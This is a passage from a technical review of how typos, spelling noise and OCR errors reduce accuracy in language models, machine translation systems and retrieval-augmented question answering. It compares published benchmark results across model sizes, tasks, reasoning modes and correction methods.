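| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 31.7 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 38.5 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 29.5 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 48.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 50.0 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

The relative drop in accuracy shrinks steadily as model size increases in Gemma and OLMo, but in Qwen the middle size has the largest relative drop. The smallest models are not a useful baseline because their accuracy is too low to fall much. In all three families, the largest model started with higher accuracy than the middle one and still lost fewer points. Qwen is the fairest comparison because its two larger models have almost the same clean score.

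Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the effect of size more cleanly by training three models of different sizes in the same way, with the same Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average relative drop barely changed, at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, and they conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size. But most of the eleven categories in that average have little to do with typos.

| Relative drop | 300 million | 1 billion | 7 billion |
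|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, scanning and spacing, English | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Typos, scanning and spacing, other languages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Spelling and grammar, English | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Spelling and grammar, other languages | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Accents and vowel marks, other languages | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Decorative characters, English | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Average of 11 categories | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

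On typos, scanning errors and spacing errors, the drop roughly halved from the smallest model to the largest. On decorative characters, such as circled letters, it didn't shrink, and such categories keep the average drop high. The two studies are therefore compatible. Size helps with typos, presumably because misspellings are common in training text and larger models learn more from them, but it does little for text that is rare in training.

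The English loss also fell in absolute terms, from about 19 points to 9. All three models answered at least 93% of the clean English questions correctly, so the improvement is not just an effect of dividing by a higher clean score. But the questions are very easy, and there is only one model of each size.

Released models show a similar trend up to a certain size. In the same test, the drop from English typos, scanning and spacing errors fell from 0.12 for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.01 for the one with 4 billion. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 30 billion parameters, did no better, but the questions were so easy that the drop could hardly shrink further.

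Training also matters. The released Llama 3.2 1B, which was trained on far more text, had a drop of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the 1-billion-parameter model that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with the same tokenizer. Bolmo, the converted byte-level model, was more fragile than subword models of similar size, but its larger version was again more robust, with a drop of 0.11 at 7 billion parameters compared with 0.23 at 1 billion.

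Results are less consistent on harder questions. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with letters mistyped, doubled or removed in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. It found no clear link between size and robustness. Phi-4, the largest model, had the largest drop on the reasoning test MuSR, at 9.8%, while the smallest model improved slightly. Gemma 2 2B scored higher with the errors than without them on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question.

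Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models are fragile because their synthetic training data contains few typos. They may be right, but weak models may also look robust on hard exams because they guess so much.

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested how well 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters sorted short requests by purpose. Typos reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance the least, but this result comes from a single random draw of typos.

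Zhu and colleagues' results show the largest gain from size. With wrong-key typos in 10% of words, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11 points on the yes/no questions of BoolQ and 18 on the maths problems of GSM8K, while Llama-3.3-70B lost one point on each. The larger model still lost 13 points on GSM8K when letters were swapped, though some of that loss probably comes from altered numbers. It also belongs to a later release, so size may not explain the whole difference between the models.

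The same study has less encouraging results for OpenAI's models, whose sizes are not public. Key slips lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 8.0 points over the four benchmarks and that of GPT-5.4, without reasoning, by 9.3, compared with 11 to 15 for the four small open models. On BoolQ, GPT-5.4 lost 11 points, more than Gemma-2-9B and far more than Llama-3.3-70B. Zhu and colleagues tested each of the large models on only 100 questions per benchmark, which gives a score near 80% a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the ranking of the large models could easily change in a bigger test.

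### Which tasks suffer most

Zhao et al. and Zhu et al. both report that typos hurt multi-step maths most. Zhao et al. found that the most robust task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, while Zhu et al. found that it was answering yes/no questions. Raw scores mostly support these findings, but they aren't adjusted for guessing. A model that guesses at random would still get about half of yes/no questions right, but almost no maths problems.

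The next table corrects for this. It uses the average scores of the four small models that Zhu and colleagues tested, with noise in 10% of words. "Share lost" is the fraction of the accuracy above guessing that was lost to the noise.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Key slips, points lost | Key slips, share lost | Swaps, points lost | Swaps, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 50% | 9.2 | 26% | 7.2 | 20% |
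| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 16.3 | 55% | 16.2 | 55% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 25% | 13.6 | 37% | 14.9 | 41% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0% | 12.9 | 19% | 24.2 | 35% |

By this measure, key slips hurt maths the least and PIQA the most. Swaps hurt maths more than key slips did, but still less than they hurt PIQA or HellaSwag. At 30% key slips, the models did no better than guessing on PIQA and only slightly better on BoolQ and HellaSwag, but they still solved 19% of the maths problems.

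The MulTypo results change in the same way. As typos rose from 10% to 70% of words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 23%, slightly less than its maths score did. But guessing gives 33% on that task, and Gemma's accuracy above that level fell by 56%. Models look robust on this task mainly because their scores can't fall far below 33%.

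When typos leave numbers unchanged, they don't hurt maths more than other tasks, even in raw points. In Hu and colleagues' HIVE tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. They lowered scores by only 1.5 points on Python programming, where the code and the worked examples stayed clean. Key slips lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o by 4 points each on GSM8K, compared with 11 and 8 on BoolQ, although Zhu and colleagues describe GSM8K as the most vulnerable benchmark for OpenAI's models too.

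Typos might reduce accuracy more on harder maths problems, but the evidence is thin. Zhao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models competition problems from AIME in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as typos increased, most of all in Bengali and Russian, and the 8-billion-parameter model was less affected than the smaller ones. But each language had only 60 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. On 100 algebra problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B scored 68% on clean text, 62% with key slips and 60% with swaps. Fillers alone lowered its score to 64%, so little of the loss can be clearly attributed to typos.

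Zhu and colleagues also report that Llama-3.3-70B's score on Chinese school maths fell from 94% to 64% when they imitated key slips by replacing characters with their neighbours in Unicode's numbering. People would rarely make this mistake, because they usually type Chinese by sound and choose from a list of characters.

### Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on pairs of requests and answers, scored higher than their base versions both with and without typos. But the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base versions when typos were added. Gemma's tuned models, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 on maths when 40% of words had typos. This partly reflects their higher starting scores, so it is weak evidence that tuning itself makes models more sensitive to typos.

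The released models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested include four pairs of base and tuned versions. In all four pairs, English typos, scanning errors and spacing errors caused a slightly larger relative drop in the tuned version, by 0.01 or 0.02. Differences that small on easy questions mean little, but they don't suggest that tuning helps. Kodavali and Singh report that tuned models are more robust, but their test changed the instructions rather than the spelling, for example by asking for four answers instead of two.

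Worked examples in the prompt don't close the gap between clean and noisy scores either. Zhao and colleagues tried zero, one, three and five examples. Gemma and Qwen improved with up to three, but their clean and noisy scores rose together, so the gap hardly changed. OLMo sometimes got worse. Examples show a model what kind of answer to give, which doesn't help it read a misspelled question.

### Two opposite results on reasoning

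Reasoning might help with typos by letting the model restate the question in clean words before solving it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Clean scores averaged 90.8% and 90.5%, respectively. The table shows the change in points when 10% of words have typos.

| Benchmark | Key slips, reasoning off | Key slips, reasoning on | Swaps, reasoning off | Swaps, reasoning on |
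|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning worsens the damage from noisy input, apparently because the model carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite for typing errors when they ran Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems. Reasoning raised the model's score on the problems without typing errors from 78.7% to 88.4%.

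| Change to the question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter instead of the right one | −7.3 | no measurable change |
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | −6.8 | −1.8 |
| Fillers added | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| Rewritten as casual speech | −6.4 | −5.5 |
| Rewritten as a prepared talk | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| Compressed into a terse question | −27.0 | −33.5 |

Qwen3-8B solved about 87% of the problems with neighbouring-key errors when it reasoned and 72% when it didn't. Reasoning helped most with wrong letters, which destroy the original tokens. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' explanation that reasoning repairs the changes that leave those tokens in place. A better explanation is that a model can work out from context that "paoer" means "paper", but can't restore a detail that a rewrite has dropped.

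### Why the results may differ

The two studies overlap only on key slips in GSM8K. In that test, reasoning increased GPT-5.4's accuracy loss by 5 points (five questions out of 100) and reduced Qwen's by 5 points (about eight questions out of 164). Answers can change by chance, so neither figure is reliable. Hu and colleagues ask readers to trust the order of their results rather than the exact values.

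They also left numbers unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues did not. This difference could explain why reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 with maths, but not why it hurt, since a changed number should spoil the answer with or without reasoning.

Altered numbers can't explain the result on HellaSwag, which accounts for most of the difference between reasoning on and off, because choosing how an everyday scene continues rarely depends on a number. Without HellaSwag, GPT-5.4's average loss from key slips is 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12.0 with it on. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss. If longer reasoning generally amplified misreadings, the loss on PIQA should have grown too.

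One possible cause is that the typos also appeared in HellaSwag's four answer options, and a model that examined each option closely may have rejected the right one because it looked faulty. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by reading the model's explanations for its wrong answers.

Reasoning helped in another experiment in the same paper, where Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. On the three non-maths benchmarks, reasoning cut the average loss from key slips from 9.7 points to 5.7, and from swapped letters from 3.0 to 0.3. On GSM8K with swapped letters, it raised accuracy from 40% to 70%. They count this as a failure because accuracy on clean text rose even more, from 42% to 90%, which widened the gap from 2 points to 20. But users whose messages contain typos would still get many more correct answers with reasoning.

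Reasoning probably helps with typos that leave a word recoverable. The evidence against this comes mainly from one model's results on one benchmark. But the evidence for it is also limited, and users of GPT-5.4 can't assume that a reasoning mode will protect them from the effects of typos.

A decisive experiment would give GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B the same misspelled questions from HellaSwag and PIQA as well as GSM8K, with reasoning on and off. Each question would need one version that leaves numbers unchanged and one that allows typos in them, and the HellaSwag endings would need both clean and misspelled versions. About 1,000 questions per benchmark would reduce the margin of error on each score to about 2.5 points, and repeated runs on clean questions would show how many answers change by chance.

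GPT-5.4 is the newest model tested in these experiments. Stronger models have come out since, so its losses are a poor guide to how much typos affect the best models of late 2026.

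## Spelling noise in machine translation

Researchers measured the effect of misspellings on machine translation years before chatbots became popular, and earlier than they did for question answering. This work began with Belinkov and Bisk (2017), who found in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* that systems that translated clean text well failed on misspelled text that people could still read.

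### How the early systems failed

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They collected human errors from Wikipedia's edit history for French, from edit history and learners' essays for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech. A program then replaced every word that had an error in the collection with its misspelled form. The German collection covered only 1,344 words, but these made up 40% of the test text. The share was 41% for French and 51% for Czech.

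They also made four kinds of artificial error by swapping two inner letters, shuffling the inner letters, shuffling all the letters, or making a single keyboard slip. They applied each kind to every word long enough to allow it. The table shows results for German in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a reference translation.

| System | Reads | Clean | Human errors | Inner swap | Keyboard slip | All letters shuffled |
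|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | Subword tokens | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| char2char | Characters | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| charCNN | Words, built from characters | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

The systems also failed in different ways. Given a German version of the scrambled "Cambridge University" message, Nematus copied most of the words untranslated. The char2char system wrote mostly real English words unrelated to the message, including "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten". A German speaker who didn't know the message translated it without trouble.

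The two character-based systems did somewhat better than Nematus on most kinds of noise, but their translations still suffered badly. Both use filters that slide along the text and respond to particular sequences of letters. In charCNN each filter spans six characters, so one wrong letter changes every six-character window that includes it, which in a short word can be all of them. The filters had learned their sequences from clean text, so they had not been trained to handle variations.

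Belinkov and Bisk also tried a system that represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors, ignoring letter order. In French it scored 34.3 whether or not the letters were scrambled, about 8 points below charCNN's score on clean text. With keyboard typos, which introduce new letters, it scored 4.3.

Google Translate did little better at the time. Human errors lowered its German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often suggested many possible word forms, correcting the spelling made the translation slightly worse.

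### Training on misspelled text

The obvious remedy was to put errors in the training text. Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN on several noisy versions of its data, with these results for German:

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Shuffled letters and keyboard slips | 32.0 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
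| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each system learned to handle the errors it had trained on and hardly any others. Training on a mix of all three kinds gave the best average but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

The success with human errors is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test errors came from the same list. Belinkov and Bisk report that the share of test words missing from the training text was about the same with human errors as without. Most of the misspellings had therefore appeared in training, and the system could have memorised them like any other words. Memorisation would also explain why training on human errors alone did so much harm on clean text. The program that inserted the errors had replaced every word on the list, so their correct spellings hardly ever appeared in training.

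Training on artificial errors didn't prepare the system for human ones, apparently because the artificial errors didn't include common kinds of human error. Of about 40 human errors examined in German, about a third followed the sound of the word, such as "gekrigt" for "gekriegt", and another third left out a letter, such as "Hausschue" for "Hausschuhe". None of the four kinds of artificial error follows the sound of a word or leaves out a letter.

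Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result by including deletions and insertions in the training noise. Their program gave each word a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of having a character deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped. It made new errors on every pass through the data so that the system couldn't memorise them. They tested the system on translation, again from German, with errors collected from human writing added at several rates.

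| German words misspelled | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

With 39% of words misspelled, noisy training recovered half of the loss. In Czech it recovered about a fifth.

These results also suggest that typos at realistic rates do much less damage than the earlier collapse might imply. The typing studies above suggest that people leave typos in roughly 3% to 16% of words. At 3%, even the system trained on clean text lost only about 1.5 points, and training on noisy text helped very little. At 10%, the loss was 6 points, which is serious but far from a breakdown.

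Deletions were the most useful part of the mixture. Without them, the score at the highest error rate fell from 23.3 to 15.0, whereas leaving out swaps made almost no difference. Training on substitutions alone didn't help. This supports Karpukhin and colleagues' explanation that earlier attempts failed because they used only substitutions and swaps. But Karpukhin and colleagues also used a newer kind of model, altered fewer words and varied the errors, and they didn't test how much each change contributed.

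### Why social media was different

The same training made little difference on Reddit posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts came from *MTNT*, a dataset that Michel and Neubig (2018) built to test translation of noisy text. For English and French, they kept comments that contained both a word absent from a large clean corpus and a line that a language model trained on that corpus rated very improbable. They then discarded the most extreme cases and had professionals translate the rest.

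Even after this selection, the English comments contained only 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words. That is ten times the rate in a standard set of news articles, but noisy training gained only 0.2 points in German at about the same rate. From the error rate alone, one would therefore expect a negligible benefit. Karpukhin and colleagues add that many of the unusual spellings, such as the French "catho" for "catholique", are too far from the standard word for random edits to imitate.

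Other methods did improve the translation of noisy Reddit comments. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) reports that all 23 entries in the competition clearly beat the baseline systems. But the higher scores may come from learning Reddit's vocabulary and style, so they are weak evidence that the systems handle misspellings better.

### What larger models changed

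*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares four kinds of translator. OPUS is a family of small models, each trained from scratch for one language pair, much like the systems of 2017. NLLB is a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model for 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI.

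They added errors to between 10% and 100% of the words, one per word, and scored the translations with COMET, a model trained to predict how people would rate them. They then fitted a straight line to each model's decline. The table shows how many COMET points each model would lose, according to that line, if every German word contained an error.

| Model | Clean score | Letters swapped | Letter dropped | Letter doubled | Neighbouring key |
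|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.2 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 64.5 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Tower | 89.6 | 28.5 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |

The four systems score within 1.4 points of each other on clean text, so a test on clean text alone would not show how differently they handle noise. With key slips in 10% of words, the line gives a loss of about 6 points for OPUS and 1 for GPT-3.5. None of the three open systems was specially trained for noise.

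Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost almost as much quality from swaps as OPUS did, while a version of NLLB of nearly the same size was about as robust as the 3.3-billion-parameter one. Tokenizers don't explain it either. Key slips in every English word raised the number of tokens per word by 74% for Tower and 80% for GPT-3.5, yet GPT-3.5 lost only about a third as much quality as Tower. This fits the evidence from the models' internals that fragmentation isn't the main cause of the damage. Peters and Martins leave the cause of the improvement open.

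The gains are also uneven across languages. GPT-3.5 would lose 20.9 points if every Korean word had a swap, almost five times its loss from German. Tower lost more from swaps when translating into English than out of it, while OPUS lost less. In their multilingual typo tests, Zhao and colleagues found that translation out of English was generally more robust than translation into it.

Better models may make the remaining errors harder to notice. As noise in the French input increased, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English while the quality of their translations declined. A half-translated sentence from Nematus is obviously wrong, but a reader who doesn't know French can't tell that a fluent English sentence is inaccurate.

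Spell-checking the text before translation is also much less useful than it was. When at least half of the English words had errors, a neural corrector raised the COMET score of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 points for some kinds of error, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On the Reddit comments, correction lowered every model's score by at least one point.

### Tests on real posts

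Measuring the effect of real misspellings requires the same sentence in its original and corrected forms. Peters and Martins used tweets that annotators had corrected by hand; about 7% of the English words in the originals were non-standard. The quality scores came from a model that doesn't need reference translations, because the tweets had none. Estimated quality in German was lower for the original tweets than for the corrected ones, by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The order was the same as in the artificial test, except that Tower's drop was smaller than NLLB's.

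*RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) pairs 1,922 Reddit sentences with corrected versions and reference translations. The sentences come from passages chosen for being far from standard, such as "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick". On a 100-point COMET scale, GPT-4 scored 2 to 3 points lower on the original sentences than on the corrected ones, depending on the target language. The other systems scored 4 to 15 points lower.

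Bawden and Sagot point out that GPT-4 may have seen the original posts in training. The correction also altered punctuation in 1,259 sentences and capitals in 1,059, while only 261 contained what the annotators marked as a spelling error. The loss of 2 to 3 points is therefore due to informal writing as a whole.

BLEU ranked the systems differently on these posts, placing some commercial systems above GPT-4. One reason may be that the reference translations are in standard language. When one post contained "moooorrreeee", a stretched "more", most systems copied the word unchanged into their German, but GPT-4 wrote "viiiieeeel", a stretched "viel" (much). A reader would probably like that translation, but it doesn't match any word in the reference.

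### Misspelled instructions

People who translate with a chatbot also write an instruction, which can contain typos too. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) studied such typos in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* They left the text to be translated and the names of the languages intact and put errors in the rest of the prompt, producing requests such as "Tranzlate dhiss from". They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models on three language pairs, with four prompts.

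Spelling errors lowered the scores more consistently than simplified phrasing did, but the choice of prompt affected them more than most realistic errors did. For one short prompt, realistic misspellings had no measurable relationship with quality. The two longer, more complex prompts were more vulnerable to misspellings.

Spelling noise mostly made the models worse at following the instruction. They added remarks, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language, but the translation itself usually changed little. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores, by contrast, more often reflected worse translations. Some models still translated when the instruction was illegible, presumably because two language names and a sentence were enough to indicate the task.

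Schmidtová and colleagues rank types of error by how strongly translation quality correlated with the noisy prompt's similarity to the original. The correlation was highest for uniformly random letter changes, at 0.77, and was 0.49 for realistic misspellings. They conclude that models cope better with realistic errors. But a correlation measures how consistently scores fall, not how far. The random changes also affected anywhere from none to nearly all of the letters, while the realistic misspellings reached only a much lower rate, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation.

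### What remains untested

Translation models clearly cope much better with simple typing errors than the systems of 2017 did. None of these later studies repeated the original test, so the size of the improvement on it is unknown. The later studies tested other errors and mostly scored translations with COMET, whose points can't be converted into BLEU.

None of these studies tested prompts with misspellings in both the instruction and the source text, as a hurried user might write, and none tested misspelled source text on the leading models of late 2026. It would also be useful to count wrong names and missed negatives directly in translations of text that people really typed.

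## Scanning errors in digitized text

Unlike typing errors, which depend on the keyboard, OCR errors depend on letter shapes and page layout. Besides misreading "rn" as "m", OCR programs confuse t with l, a with u, O with 0 and I with 1. They also put spaces inside words, turning the Spanish "aclamación" into "aclamaci ón". These examples come from *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen ways of extracting text from Spanish studies of the Visigothic kingdom.

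Old print causes further errors. Eighteenth-century English printers used a long s that looks like an f, and often joined c and t into one shape. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which OCR turned "general scope" into "gneralfcope" and "picture" into "pi&ure".

A scanning program can recognize every letter correctly and still misread the layout. On a two-column page, it may read straight across and mix lines from different paragraphs. In a table, it may copy a number correctly but lose the row or column heading that explains it.

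### Character and word error rates

The character error rate (CER) compares the OCR output with a correct transcription:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions in the shortest series of edits that turns the correct text into the digitized text, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words. For the sentence "Witteric deposed Liuva II", N is 25 for CER, including spaces, and 4 for WER.

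| OCR output | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Witteric dep osed Liuva II | 4% | 50% |
| Witteric dcposcd Liuva II | 8% | 25% |
| Witteric deposed Liuva 11 | 8% | 25% |

The broken word has the lowest CER but the highest WER, because it counts as one wrong word and one extra word. The last two lines have identical error rates, but only the last gets the deposed king's name wrong. Gómez Rey and colleagues give an example of this failure in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents retrieved by a search system. When asked whom Witteric deposed, their system answered "Liuva 11".

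A reader can recover "deposed" from its remaining letters and the rest of the sentence, as with most of the simulated scanning errors described earlier. A historian might also guess that "11" was originally "II". But if OCR turned the year 1736 into 1786, often nothing in the text would reveal the error.

Errors in names also block searches. Four out of five queries on Gallica, the digital library of the French national library, contain a name (Hamdi et al., 2020, *Assessing and Minimizing the Impact of OCR Quality on NER*). *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, by Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues, therefore criticises the character and word error rates for treating all errors alike.

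### Early work on historical text

Before chatbots, researchers tested how OCR errors affected separate programs for each task. *Assessing the impact of OCR quality on downstream NLP tasks* (van Strien, Beelen and colleagues, 2020), one of the broadest studies, covered sentence splitting, grammatical parsing, name recognition, search and topic modelling. It found that OCR errors harmed some tasks much more than others.

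*When to use OCR post-correction for named entity recognition?* (2020) cites earlier findings that a word error rate of 15% can lower the score for recognising names by about 8 points, and that sentence splitting and parsing suffer more. In a study by Hamdi and others, the name-recognition score fell from 90% to 50% as the character error rate rose from 2% to 30%. Chiron, Doucet and colleagues found in *Impact of OCR errors on the use of digital libraries* (2017) that OCR errors caused users to miss 7% of the relevant documents in their searches.

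Sorting whole documents by subject was much easier. *Is your OCR good enough?* found that OCR errors in Dutch texts generally did not harm document classification or topic modelling. Hundreds of words indicate a document's subject, so a few wrong ones matter little, whereas a name may appear only once.

### Answering questions from old newspapers and books

In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) tested language models on about 60,000 questions in English, French and German. A model wrote the questions from corrected passages, and six models then answered them, once from the corrected passage and once from the raw OCR text. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the exact reference answer, with the relative drop in brackets.

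| Model | English, corrected → raw | French, corrected → raw | German, corrected → raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 → 48.7 (15%) | 54.8 → 43.0 (22%) | 15.9 → 5.3 (66%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 → 52.0 (12%) | 51.4 → 41.3 (20%) | 15.4 → 5.3 (65%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.2 → 49.2 (8%) | 52.6 → 42.1 (20%) | 11.6 → 4.5 (61%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.9 → 51.4 (11%) | 48.3 → 39.0 (19%) | 11.2 → 4.6 (59%) |
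| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4 → 48.8 (9%) | 54.0 → 43.2 (20%) | 17.7 → 6.2 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.0 → 54.3 (9%) | 57.6 → 46.1 (20%) | 16.4 → 6.5 (60%) |

The larger models lost less in English, but size made almost no difference in French. The models also lost about twice as much in French as in English, which is odd because the average CER in French was only half as high (5.2% against 9.9%). The English reference text is a likely cause. Most of the English passages came from an older dataset for which GPT-3.5 had produced the corrected version, so the reference text may itself contain errors. On 513 English questions with a hand-corrected reference, Gemma 2 lost 20%, the same as in French.

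The German results are weak evidence about the effect of OCR errors. Native speakers rated the correctness of the German reference answers at 1.6 out of 5, and the models rarely matched those answers even when they had the corrected text. Piryani and colleagues suggest that German is more vulnerable because of its compound words, but the poor question-answer pairs and an average character error rate of 28% are enough to explain the drop in performance.

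Exact matching also exaggerates the harm. In a German example, OCR turned "Bürgermeister" (mayor) into "Bürgermeistet", and the model wrote "Bürgermeistet Mousson" in its answer. Piryani and colleagues call this answer incorrect, but it identifies the right person. On BERTScore, which compares meaning more loosely, no model lost more than 5.1% in English or 1.8% in French. The true loss for a reader probably lies between the two measures.

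### Losses at each stage of a RAG system

In these tests the model always had the right passage. A RAG system must first find it, and OCR errors can interfere with both retrieving the passage and answering from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, built a benchmark called OHRBench to measure the two effects separately. It has 8,561 pages from textbooks, laws, financial reports, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administrative documents. Its 8,498 questions depend on plain text, tables, formulas, charts or the order of paragraphs.

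The retrieval score measures how much of the evidence for an answer appears in the two passages the search returns. The answering score measures how closely a model's answer matches the reference when the model receives the right page. The last column combines the two steps, as in a working system.

| Source of the text | Retrieval | Answering | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked text | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
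| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Even the best OCR lowered the whole system's final score by 14%. MinerU lowered the retrieval score by 28% but the final score by only 17%. This may be partly because retrieval is scored by comparing the retrieved text with the evidence as written in the correct text, so a search that finds the right page still loses points if the page contains OCR errors.

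Much of the loss comes from charts. MinerU cannot convert them into text, and its whole-system score on chart questions was 9.3, compared with 32.9 for the hand-checked text. On plain-text questions it scored 41.4 against 45.0, a loss of 8%. MinerU ordered paragraphs better than Qwen2.5-VL, scoring 17.8 against 8.8 on questions that depended on paragraph order.

Zhang and colleagues then separated wrong content, which they call semantic noise, from changes in formatting. They produced semantic noise by running three OCR systems on page images they had blurred, bent or stained, so the recognition errors were natural even though the damage was artificial. They produced formatting noise by using a program to insert bold and italic commands, extra table lines and different codes for the same symbols into the correct text. They matched the two kinds of noise by the share of questions whose evidence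 had changed.

When wrong content affected more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and models lost nearly half their score, including keyword search and a method that compares meaning. Formatting noise hardly affected plain-text questions. On tables, formulas and charts, it lowered retrieval scores by at most 12.7% and answering scores by at most 9.1%.

Formatting can be harmful, though. With text from Microsoft's Azure OCR, Qwen2-7B scored 33.8, close to its 36.2 on correct text, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 35.9 to 24.0. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Azure's formatting tags caused Llama's drop. Formatting can also carry meaning. If OCR omits a strikethrough, a deleted contract clause looks valid even though every letter is correct. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, a benchmark of 11 types of difficult document, likewise found that errors in structure and meaning can make retrieval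 fail even when CER and WER are low.

### Correction by language models

Archives hold millions of pages that they scanned years ago and cannot afford to scan again, so correcting the existing text is an appealing alternative. Kanerva and colleagues had seven models correct scanned text from eighteenth-century English books and old Finnish newspapers. GPT-4o removed 58% of the character errors in English and 12% in Finnish. Llama-3.1-70B removed 39% in English but made the Finnish text much worse, as did nearly every other open model.

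These figures do not count some modernised spellings as errors. Models tend to replace the long s with an ordinary s, and the Finnish "w" with "v". If such changes are counted, GPT-4o's improvement in English shrinks to 35%, and its Finnish output is worse than the raw OCR. Modern letters make the text easier to search, but they remove evidence that historians of spelling need.

Gómez Rey and colleagues had Qwen3-8B correct the output of five extraction methods and told it to invent nothing. Accuracy, defined as 100% minus the character error rate, fell for all five. The best method, Marker, dropped from 98.7% to 82.8%. It lost the most on clean scans, where accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7% even though there was almost nothing to fix. Each document type had only three documents, so one or two complete failures could account for much of that drop.

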